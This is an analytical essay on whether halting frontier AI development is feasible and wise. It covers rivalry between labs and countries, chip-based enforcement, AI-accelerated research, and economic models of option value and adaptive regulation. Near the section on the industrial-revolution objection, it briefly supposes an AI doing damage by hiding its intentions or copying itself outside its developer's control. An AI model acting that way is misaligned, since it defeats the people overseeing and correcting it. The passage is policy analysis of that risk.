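In August 2025, 55 per cent of Americans and 37 per cent of American workers used generative AI, according to *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026). OpenAI alone serves around a billion people worldwide. AI use by American firms is rising too, but Soto and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that most firms do not use it intensively. Productivity has not clearly grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in other industries.

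If all AI systems stopped working tomorrow, software companies would probably suffer most, and many other people would lose a convenience. The disruption from such a shutdown grows as firms reorganise their work around AI. A halt to training would not cause this disruption, because firms would keep the models they already use. People would miss the improvements that further training might have brought, which could be very valuable, especially in medicine, but they would not have to dismantle anything they depend on.

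Dependence on existing models could still make training politically harder to halt. Barnett expects that people who value AI at work or as a companion may oppose restraint in general, although job losses and misuse could turn them against AI.

### Rivalry

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. The United States and China may be in the same position. Or they may be in what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side would rather stop as long as the other stops too. The numbers below, chosen for illustration, show what each outcome might be worth to one side:

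| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stop (either game) | 3 | 0 |
| Continue (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 1 |
| Continue (assurance game) | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, continuing always earns a side one point more than stopping, so a side will stop only if continuing carries a penalty of more than one point. In the assurance game, stopping is the better choice if the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to stop.

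The game the two countries are playing depends on what their leaders believe. A leader who thinks nobody could control a superintelligence sees no gain in building one first. A leader who agrees with Trump that the winner in AI wins outright has a strong reason to continue, particularly if the rival stops. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of Krueger's co-authors on the hardwired pause, assume an assurance game. They said in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that their plan covers only the case in which both countries want to pause, as long as each can verify that the other has paused.

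A country that stopped AI development alone would put itself at a disadvantage, though for the United States this might not happen at once. Fithian said all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the combined AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10 per cent of that of OpenAI and Anthropic together. But some Chinese open models trail the frontier by only months, so the United States has a much smaller lead in models than in hardware.

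Barnett expects an agreement to become harder to reach if more countries develop frontier AI. But he thinks countries that refuse inspections could later accept them, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an AI agreement could be even harder to reach than the Cold War nuclear treaties.

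### AI that helps to build AI

AI companies now depend on their own products. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. METR estimated that Anthropic's work had recently sped up about twofold, though the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of this acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI, and ruled out extra computing power as the explanation. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

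OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents could complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours by October, up from 23 per cent in March. The company also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. The companies would therefore lose a lot if they had to work without agents, and the loss is growing as agents improve.

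A halt to training would let people keep using existing AI agents, but a halt to research might not, because agents can look for better training methods without a large training run. Dependence on existing models could therefore undermine a research halt. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using classifiers to scan what people ask models to do and what the models produce. This would give high confidence in compliance only if it covered virtually every cluster able to run a capable model. If models become able to do AI research on their own, governments may have to control their use to stop progress. OpenAI reports that humans are still central to its research, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls full recursive self-improvement "not inevitable".

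### Whether governments can control training through chips

Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded the AI company Adaption, told NDTV that a slowdown is "largely a cosmetic statement" because highly capable models are already in circulation. She is right that people would keep using those models, but her conclusion that a slowdown would change little follows only if they are the main source of danger. Hooker does not consider extinction a credible risk and worries more about misinformation and unequal access, so the conclusion fits her view, but it does not address fears about what the next models could do.

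Responding to claims that AI development is inevitable, Krueger says it "isn't a force of nature" but a multi-trillion-dollar investment in chips. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. A single machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by three people who co-wrote the hardwired-pause plan, explains that ASML in turn depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for its mirrors.

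Frontier training is also difficult to hide because of its scale. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. A company that wanted to repeat this in secret would have to pretend the chips were doing something else for all that time. Training a small model on a single computer, however, may be impossible to detect.

Existing chips are harder to control than new ones. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged in July that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* (Tom's Hardware). In November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Thailand and four other countries, according to *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*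 (CBS News). These export controls show that a government can lose track of a large number of chips, but they don't directly test a plan to stop making training chips altogether, because they try to keep chips from China while Nvidia sells them in much of the world.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that new AI chips are slow to replace old ones, so the changeover would take years. In the meantime, inspectors would have to monitor the old chips with tools that Fithian acknowledges are still in development.

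Governments will also lose some of their control as training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, an equally capable one would take about 1,200 in four years at the slower rate, or fewer than 30 in two years at the faster rate. A halt on large training runs might slow this progress, but Barnett thinks governments would also have to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. According to an article in Mint, a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly efficiency improves.

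Developers can also spread one training run over many sites. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (weights) across continents, over ordinary internet connections. At two bytes per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model takes up 20 gigabytes, about a fiftieth of the size of the best open models. Distributed training still requires many chips, so it threatens a halt mainly if large numbers of chips are untracked or exempt. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but this would intrude more on their owners' privacy.

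Stopping frontier training is therefore still technically possible, and the evidence does not establish the second premise in this case. A halt would be expensive, and it becomes more expensive and harder to enforce each year.

### Whether the claim makes itself true

Under the third premise, a halt also needs people willing to make sacrifices for it. Holliday himself thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of a hardwired pause. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, goes further, arguing that markets, militaries and the spread of knowledge have largely ensured that the race will continue, and that a pause would fail as soon as one side suspected the other of cheating.

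In the assurance game, claiming that AI is unstoppable can help make it so. If each government thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to stop, both will stop. If experts persuade them that AI is unstoppable and the figure falls to 40 per cent, both will continue, and the experts will seem to have been right. Investors can have a similar effect. If they expect training to continue, they fund data centres that make stopping more expensive.

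Other parts of the claim do not depend on what people believe. Nobody can recall published weights. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides keep developing AI, whatever each expects the other to do, unless someone changes the payoffs. If governments agree to a halt they cannot verify, trusting the agreement will not protect them from a rival that cheats.

People's willingness to stop AI development has already changed in some cases. Axios reported that OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack. An administration hostile to AI regulation forced Anthropic to withdraw its best model. Krueger also points to the midterm elections, in which 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. The votes are weaker evidence than he suggests, because people can oppose a data centre over their power bills without wanting to stop AI. But they do show that the industry can lose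 politically when it wants to expand.

### What would follow if a halt were impossible

If the first three premises were true of training, the fourth also held, and government rules reduced the risks, governments would have good reason to manage AI development. But Barnett points out that slowing or steering development requires largely the same monitoring as halting it. Anyone who thinks a halt is impossible because nobody can check what happens in data centres should therefore also doubt that governments could enforce strict limits on training.

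Amir tries to avoid this problem by proposing rules that benefit each country whatever its rivals do, such as human control over any use of lethal force and an emergency hotline between governments. Legal liability and company safety reports also require less monitoring than limits on training do.

Even if existing commitments were a sound reason to continue AI development, they would not determine how fast it should go. Amodei's waiting periods and Trump's refusal to limit the pace are both compatible with continuing. To choose between them, governments need to know how much risk a delay would remove and what benefits it would postpone. They cannot work out either from the amount people have invested in AI.

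## Irreversible decisions and the value of waiting

According to the fourth premise of the argument from reversibility, when nobody knows which of two courses is wrong, society should risk the mistake it could correct. In the 1970s, economists worked out when this is good advice. They wrote about forests and roads, but their reasoning applies to any irreversible decision.

An *irreversible decision* is one that nobody can undo, or that is far harder to undo than to make. Without the second half of the definition, it would be hard to say which decisions are reversible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that even someone who plays tennis for an afternoon instead of working can never get that afternoon back. He thinks permanence matters only when the loss is also serious. For example, losing a wisdom tooth is permanent,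 but people don't take special precautions to prevent it.

### The result of Arrow, Fisher and Henry

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered how a government should decide whether to keep a redwood forest as wilderness or let loggers clear it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied plans for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A government that keeps a forest can still clear it later, but it cannot undo the clearing.

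An ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and recommends the course with the higher total. Henry proved that planners who treat uncertain benefits as if they were equal to their average will make irreversible decisions too often, because they overlook that they may know more later. If they leave a forest standing for now, they can decide whether to fell it once they know more about its worth, such as whether it holds valuable species. *Option value* is the extra worth a choice has because it leaves a better-informed choice open for later. Arrow and Fisher concluded, in a passage that Sunstein quotes, that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails".

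A later paper by Arrow's co-author, *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997), gives a short proof. Let *K* be next year's benefit from keeping the forest and *F* the benefit from felling it, both unknown today. If the government will learn their values before it chooses again, it can expect to get E[max(*K*, *F*)], the average of whichever turns out larger. If it will learn nothing, the best it can expect is max(E[*K*], E[*F*]), the larger of the two averages. The first is never smaller than the second, because choosing the better course in each case cannot do worse than choosing one course for all cases. The difference between them, called the option value, is zero if the same course would be best whatever the government learned.

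Waiting therefore has this extra value only if people are uncertain, cannot undo one of the choices, and expect to learn something that could change their decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, states that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A government has to decide whether to allow a new technology. If the technology is benign, it will bring benefits worth 100. If it is harmful, it will do irreparable damage worth 400. The chance of harm is 10 per cent. The government can decide now or wait for one period. Gains and losses that come one period later are multiplied by a discount factor of 0.9.

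| | If benign (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 100 | −400 | 50 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then go ahead | 90 | −360 | 45 |
| Go ahead now, with withdrawal possible | 100 | −50 | 85 |

Going ahead now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50. Never using the technology is worth 0, so going ahead is the better of these two options. But if the government waits and learns the truth, it will allow the technology only if it is benign. Waiting therefore offers a 90 per cent chance of a benefit worth 90, which makes it worth 81.

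If the government waits and learns nothing, it faces the same gamble one period later, which is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45, or 5 less than taking the gamble now. Learning the truth adds 36. If *q* is the chance of learning it, waiting is worth 45 + 36*q*, which is more than 50 when *q* is above 5/36, or about 14 per cent. Above that threshold, the government should wait even if it will probably learn nothing.

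*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes two definitions of option value, one from environmental economics and the other from finance, which here give 36 and 31 (81 minus 50). The 36 is what learning is worth to a government that has already decided to wait. The 31 is what the government gains by waiting instead of making the best choice available today. Traeger shows that the two definitions can differ, as they do here, although Fisher had argued that they were equivalent. The 31 is more useful for deciding whether to wait, because it is the most that the government should give up for the chance to do so.

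The last row of the table changes one assumption, so that the government could withdraw a harmful technology after it had done damage worth only 50. Going ahead would then be worth 85, and waiting would still be worth 81. The government should go ahead, because it can limit the damage from a mistake and the benefits start sooner. It should do so whenever the damage before withdrawal would be less than 90.

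The fourth premise is too strong, since a small enough chance of permanent harm does not justify waiting. If the chance of harm were 2 per cent instead of 10, going ahead would be worth 90 and waiting would be worth 88.2, even if waiting were certain to reveal the truth. The government should then go ahead despite the risk of permanent harm. It also should not wait indefinitely for an answer. With a 10 per cent chance of harm, waiting five periods to learn the truth is worth about 53, slightly more than going ahead, but waiting six is worth only 48, less than going ahead.

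*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that delay can also make sense if an action will become more beneficial later. Suppose engineers used the extra period to halve the chance of harm to 5 per cent, but the government never found out whether the technology was benign. Waiting would be worth 0.9 × (95 − 20) = 67.5, still more than 50. Amodei's hope that an extra year or two of alignment research could make AI safer is a reason of this kind.

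### Risk aversion and the precautionary principle

The government in the example should wait even though it is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome. A risk-averse government would prefer a certain gain to a gamble with the same average, or even a slightly higher one, but the case for waiting does not depend on that preference. Henry's result also holds for risk-neutral planners.

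Risk aversion and option value can lead to different decisions. If nobody could ever find out whether the technology was harmful, a very risk-averse government might still ban it permanently, but waiting would have no option value because it would reveal nothing about the harm. Some environmental economists use "option value" for a different quantity, which depends on risk aversion and can be negative. Arrow and Fisher called the value of waiting for information "quasi-option value" to distinguish the two.

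The precautionary principle is a rule about what to do when evidence of harm is incomplete. Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require anyone whose activity might cause harm to prove that the activity is safe. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the strongest versions "literally paralyzing" because regulation and inaction both create risks, so the principle would forbid both.

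An argument from option value depends on estimates of how likely and how large the harm is, what would be lost by delaying, and how much people will learn in the meantime. Its recommendation may change with these estimates, and it does not assign the burden of proof to anyone. The Statement on Superintelligence is closer to the stronger precautionary principle, because it would keep a prohibition in place until scientists broadly agree that development is safe. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, combine the two approaches. They think governments should err on the side of caution about AI because the harm could be near-existential, but should also be ready to expand, revise or abandon their rules as evidence comes in.

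Some people who call a loss irreversible mean that nothing could make up for it. Sunstein gives the example of species extinction, where people who object to the loss of tigers do not regard them as equivalent to any sum of money. Someone who thinks of human extinction this way may refuse to put −400 and +100 on the same scale. But Sunstein does not conclude that such a loss is infinitely bad, and this view does not settle how much people should give up to make the loss less likely.

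### When better information does not favour caution

Intuitively, people who expect to learn more should commit to less in the meantime. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that this holds for all-or-nothing decisions like the one in the example. The more informative the coming evidence is, the weaker the case for a final decision now. He also found that a planner who can pave over any amount of farmland, but can never turn a highway back into a farm, should pave less if better information is on the way.

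But Epstein also found cases in which better information has the opposite effect. In one, a person divides a fixed sum between spending, which is irreversible, and saving over three periods. The return on later savings is uncertain, but some evidence about it will arrive before the second decision. This gives the saver a reason to keep more money until then, when the evidence can be used. But the evidence will also help the saver invest better, so the saver can expect to be better off later and has less need to save now.

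Which effect is stronger depends on the saver's relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as a person gets richer. The prospect of better information makes the saver save more if relative risk aversion is below 1 and spend more if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the prospect has no effect.

In another case, a firm orders machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers after learning more. If workers can easily do the machines' job, the firm should order fewer machines and wait to see how many workers it needs. If workers are little use without machines, the firm may do better to order more, because otherwise it could not take advantage of a high price. An early commitment can therefore make later information more valuable.

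A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, finds that expecting to learn more is a reason for caution in a wider range of problems than economists had recognised. It also confirms that there are exceptions, particularly when people are very unwilling to move consumption from one period to another.

Deciding whether to allow a technology whose harm would be irreversible is like Epstein's all-or-nothing case. Setting the pace of AI development is different because governments can choose from a range of speeds, and the prospect of better information does not by itself show that they should choose a slower one. The best pace also depends on whether researchers would learn more at a slower or a faster pace.

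### Irreversible costs on both sides

In the worked example, waiting only postpones benefits, but regulation often has permanent costs as well. A company that installs equipment to comply with a rule cannot get its money back if the rule turns out to be unnecessary. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) analysed the resulting tension in environmental policy. Some pollutants stay in the environment so long that a government might want to cut emissions before it knows how much harm they do. But money spent on pollution control may turn out to be wasted, which is a reason to spend less until the government knows more.

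Sunstein writes that environmental regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". His main example is climate policy. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, but power companies cannot recover what they spend on reducing emissions, and they may turn to nuclear power, which has its own long-lasting risks. People have used option value to argue both for acting quickly on climate change and for acting slowly. Sunstein thinks the permanent damage from warming justifies the permanent costs of preventing it, but he bases this on the size of the losses on each side. In a model by Saphores and Carr, the two kinds of irreversibility have opposing effects when uncertainty about the environment is small. When uncertainty is large enough, society should cut pollution at once.

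People sometimes put a high value on waiting before they accept a protective measure. The OECD chapter describes a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. Researchers estimated how much compensation people would need to commit to the improvements now instead of taking another year to learn about them. The compensation came to more than 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvements altogether. The sample was small, but the result illustrates how option value can count against a precaution.

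A halt to AI development would also cause irreversible losses. Some patients would die before AI helped to find a treatment for them. After a hardwired pause like Krueger's, restarting production of training chips might be expensive. The discount factor in the example accounts for the loss from receiving benefits late, including lives lost in the meantime, but not for damage to industries or the chance that a government never lifts the halt. If those extra losses exceeded 31, going ahead would be better than waiting, even if the government were certain to learn the truth.

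Option value may also matter less than the basic estimates of harm and benefit. The OECD chapter describes a study by Bulte and colleagues of whether Costa Rica should keep its tropical forests or turn them into farmland. Uncertainty about the forests' value justified keeping more of them, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests are worth to the rest of the world. Similarly, someone who thinks AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and someone who puts the chance at 20 per cent will probably disagree about a halt, even if they agree on how much there is to learn.

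### Would the rule have delayed the industrial revolution?

Matthew Barnett, who favours accelerating AI and is not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*, objected to the option-value argument in February 2024 in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread he began on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2020. He wrote that anyone who wants to delay AI to preserve option value should also have wanted to delay the industrial revolution. Large changes are usually harder to reverse than small ones, so he thinks the argument amounts to a general rule of delaying large changes, which would have held back much of the social, material and moral progress of the past.

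He returns to the point in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), where he sees no reason to believe that humanity would be better off if Britain had industrialised far more cautiously. He also cannot identify any historical case in which general caution about a momentous change was clearly vindicated. Caution also has a downside, since governments usually have to restrict people's freedom to impose it.

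Barnett is right to reject a rule of delaying every large change, but Arrow, Fisher and Henry did not propose one. Their result gives a reason to wait only if people can learn something useful in time, which was doubtful in the 18th century. Michael_PJ, another user of the forum, replied to Barnett that people then could not have used whatever they learned from a delay, but that caution might have been right if they could have. A British government that stopped the spread of steam engines in 1780 would have had little chance of discovering how coal smoke affects health or how carbon dioxide affects the climate, and it would have prolonged severe poverty. Later laws could reduce many of the early harms, such as child labour and dangerous machinery, without abolishing factories.

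A good outcome does not show that going ahead was the right decision. In the worked example, the technology turns out to be benign nine times out of ten. In those cases, waiting would look pointless in hindsight, although it was the better policy given what the government knew. Past successes are especially weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because if an earlier technology had caused it, nobody would be alive to observe the failure.

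Barnett also disputes how bad the harm from AI would be. In his 2026 essay, he contrasts AI with an asteroid that wipes out all intelligent life. He argues that AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably survive and build a civilisation, which might spread through space. He regards humanity's destruction as a disaster for the 8 billion people alive today, but does not think it would eliminate all the future's potential value.

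This argument concerns the size of the loss, not its permanence, since nobody could bring humanity back in either case. Barnett thinks AI systems would probably be conscious and that their interests would matter about as much as ours. People who think AI systems could not be conscious, or who care about humanity's survival in particular, will consider the loss much greater than he does. If people could learn more about AI consciousness before building such systems, that would be a further reason to wait.

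Barnett would accept a one-year delay to AI if it reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced the risk by one point. He reasons that AI might have saved nearly a billion people who would die during that decade. This figure is too high, because about 60 million people die each year from all causes, or about 600 million in a decade.

His two judgements still hold after the correction, even if only people alive today count. If AI ended all deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would allow about 60 million deaths. Lowering the risk of killing 8 billion people by 0.75 percentage points would save as many lives in expectation. Delaying one year to lower the risk by ten points is therefore a very good exchange, and delaying ten years to lower it by one point is a bad one. AI would not end all deaths at once, so a smaller reduction in risk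 would justify each year of delay. If future generations also count, the reduction could be smaller still.

To answer the industrial-revolution objection, supporters of a halt must show that AI could do harm on a scale that steam engines could not, and that nobody could stop the harm in time. They need not show that a catastrophe is likely, because a smaller chance of harm is enough to justify waiting when the permanent damage would be greater. In the worked example, if waiting is certain to reveal whether the harm would occur, it is better than going ahead when the chance of harm is above 10 per cent for permanent damage of 90, 2.4 per cent for damage of 400, and 0.25 per cent for damage of 4,000.

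Supporters of a halt need a separate argument that the harm from AI would be permanent. People often manage to withdraw a dangerous product after the first accidents, and Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline within a day. Supporters therefore need to explain how an AI system could do most of its damage before anyone withdrew it, for instance by hiding its intentions or copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. Nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are public, but the harm would be catastrophic only if the model could cause a catastrophe that people with other AI systems could not prevent.

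## Whether more is learned by waiting or by going ahead

In the worked example, the government could learn the truth by letting time pass. This is *learning by waiting*, which means finding out about a technology's dangers over time without scaling it up. *Learning by doing* means finding out about them by building and using more of the technology. If people learn about AI mostly by doing, a halt delays the evidence along with the technology. Economists have built several models of AI policy since 2023, and the models' results differ largely because of different assumptions about how people learn.

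### When time alone brings the evidence

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every sector that uses it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

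The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one is coming. In one numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years the chance has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. Each sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. The least dangerous sectors should therefore adopt it first, and the others should follow, slowly to begin with and then faster. If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

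A technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. This is because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and because more of its benefits lie in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. If the technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Companies left to themselves would adopt it too early, because they bear only part of the damage.

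The model's weakest assumption is that a society that never used AI would discover its dangers as quickly as one that used it everywhere. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption mostly for simplicity, and they acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn or might increase the risk. The 40- and 60-year figures also depend on how soon a disaster would become apparent, a value they chose for illustration.

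### Harms that appear only in use

Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his model, a government sees evidence of harm only if people use the technology, and wider use makes the evidence more likely to appear. The government decides how widely to allow the technology in the first period, looks for signs of harm, and then decides again for the second.

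Suppose that full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period but also does damage of 4 if the technology is harmful, and that the second period counts for 0.9 times as much as the first. With these invented numbers, the model gives the following best levels of use in the first period:

| Chance that the technology is harmful | If nobody can learn anything | If the government can withdraw it | If the government cannot withdraw it |
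|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full use | Full use | 69% of full use |
| 28% | None | Full use | 42% of full use |
| 45% | None | None | None |

When the chance of harm is 28 per cent, the first period of full use has an expected value of 1 − 0.28 × 4 = −0.12. A government that could learn nothing from full use would not allow it. But if the government can withdraw the technology, it should accept this small expected loss, because it will then know whether to continue. If it cannot withdraw the technology, it should try it on a limited scale. A government that puts the chance at 20 per cent would allow full use even if it could learn nothing, but if it cannot withdraw the technology, the chance to learn is a reason to hold back a little.

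Acemoglu and Lensman assume what Gans calls "lab learning", in which tests can reveal a technology's harms before anyone uses it, as they often do for medicines. In that case, the government has no reason to speed up the technology's use in order to learn. But Gans thinks tests can miss effects that depend on how people behave. For instance, a new social media algorithm may seem harmless at first and change people's behaviour only after millions use it.

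The model works only if the government survives the first period and can act on what it has learned. This is plausible for the harms Gans has in mind, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. If the harm is human extinction, using AI provides valuable evidence only if smaller accidents come first. The Hugging Face attack was such an accident, but nobody can be sure that every serious danger will cause a smaller accident first.

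His argument also counts more against restricting the use of AI than against halting training. Most proposals for a halt would leave existing models in use, so people would keep discovering the harms those models do, but not what stronger models would do, because nobody would have built any.

### A cap that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it down again. People learn more both as the scale grows and as time passes, and the company may know things that the regulator does not. The company is also too eager to scale up from society's point of view, because it gains more than society does if the technology turns out well, or suffers less if it turns out badly.

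They look for the policy that does best in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however eager it is to scale the technology. That policy is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the company may have scaled by each date. The regulator sets the cap by working out what it would do with its own information if it ran the company, and adjusts it as evidence comes in. The company may go more slowly than the cap allows, but because it is more eager than society, it will do so only when caution is also in society's interest, for instance because it has seen a worrying result.

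Other policies can match this guarantee, but the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later. This matters because a company that expected new rules might slow down or speed up just to influence them.

The result concerns the form of the policy, not the height of the cap. If the evidence is bad enough, the cap should not rise at all, which amounts to a pause, so the result does not favour pacing AI development over pausing it. The guarantee also does not rule out a catastrophe, because the regulator will accept some danger if the expected benefits are large enough. The weakest assumptions are that the cap applies to a single company with no foreign rivals, that the regulator can enforce it perfectly, and that the regulator can estimate the benefits and harms well enough to set the cap.

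Koh and Sanguanmoo add that time is also useful because people can use it to make a technology safer. How useful it is depends on how much each month of safety research reduces the danger.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a government can promise without knowing that productivity. (Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is not the Gans of the two-period model.) The first promise is a ceiling on the *hazard*, the monthly risk that people permanently lose control of AI. The second is a deadline, under which no stage of AI development may arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, because a foreign rival could otherwise catch up.

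In the model, a company divides its compute between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. Running a dangerous model creates some hazard every month, and each step to a stronger model creates more. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces both:

hazard = (hazard of running the current model + hazard of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

Each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves the hazard. Gan assumes that knowledge gained from today's models protects people equally well from later ones.

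The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, rather than measurements. In the group's worked example, full-speed progress from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the overall risk would fall to about 40 per cent. Gan treats that policy as equivalent to a 12-month pause and calculates that, for the risk to fall that far, each month of safety research using the usual 5 per cent of a company's compute would have to remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. Gan calls this the fitted productivity.

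No policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the fitted value. The ceiling is a hazard of about 5 per cent a month for the three leading companies together. Running the final model without any safety research would create 57 times that hazard, so research has to halve it 5.8 times. Devoting all compute to safety would give safety research 20 times its usual compute but, because of diminishing returns, make it only 2.7 times as fast. At the fitted value, one halving would then take 2.9 months and 5.8 halvings about 17 months, which is 57 per cent of the 30 months the companies have (the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12).

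Gan proposes a policy called *learn-then-replay*. For 12 months, a company stops making AI more capable and devotes all its compute to safety research. It then develops AI at the original pace, a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so development that would have taken half of it takes an eighth, and safety research gets the rest. The policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as the fitted value. At 69 per cent, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. If productivity is between 57 and 69 per cent of the fitted value, Gan does not know whether any policy would work.

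Better evidence would reduce what customers lose under the promises. If the government could be sure that productivity was at least the fitted value, 7.5 months of learning would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1 per cent. The risk would again be 8 per cent.

The ceiling gives less protection than it seems to. A hazard of 5 per cent a month for 30 months means a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe. The risk under learn-then-replay is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time.

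The most doubtful assumption is that early knowledge keeps its full value. If half of it became useless as AI grew more capable, learn-then-replay would need safety research to be more productive than the fitted value. The policy also leaves customers with no service for 30 months. Gan assumes that compute would still double every six months, but doesn't consider who would pay for it.

Many people would also dispute the 75 per cent figure. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates are 5 to 10 per cent. Lower estimates do not change the productivity thresholds if the government lowers the ceiling in proportion, but they affect whether the smaller risk justifies the same loss of services.

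If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make things worse, because companies spend longer running each dangerous model. In the scenario, cutting the share of compute for capability research from 50 to 7.7 per cent would then raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, because the company would have more compute afterwards and would pass through the most dangerous stages faster. Other writers fear instead that compute accumulated during a pause would make later progress dangerously fast, an effect called an *overhang*. Gan's result depends on the hazard of advancing being proportional to speed. If the hazard rises more steeply than that, the pause could increase the risk.

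### Moving fast, then pausing briefly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks a short pause is most useful near the end of development. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Stuart Russell and others make.

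He counts only the interests of people alive today, who can expect to live about 40 more years on average. He supposes that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence at once is then better than never launching it, even if the chance that it kills everyone is 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people can expect now. The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would be 33 per cent if superintelligence added only 20 years.

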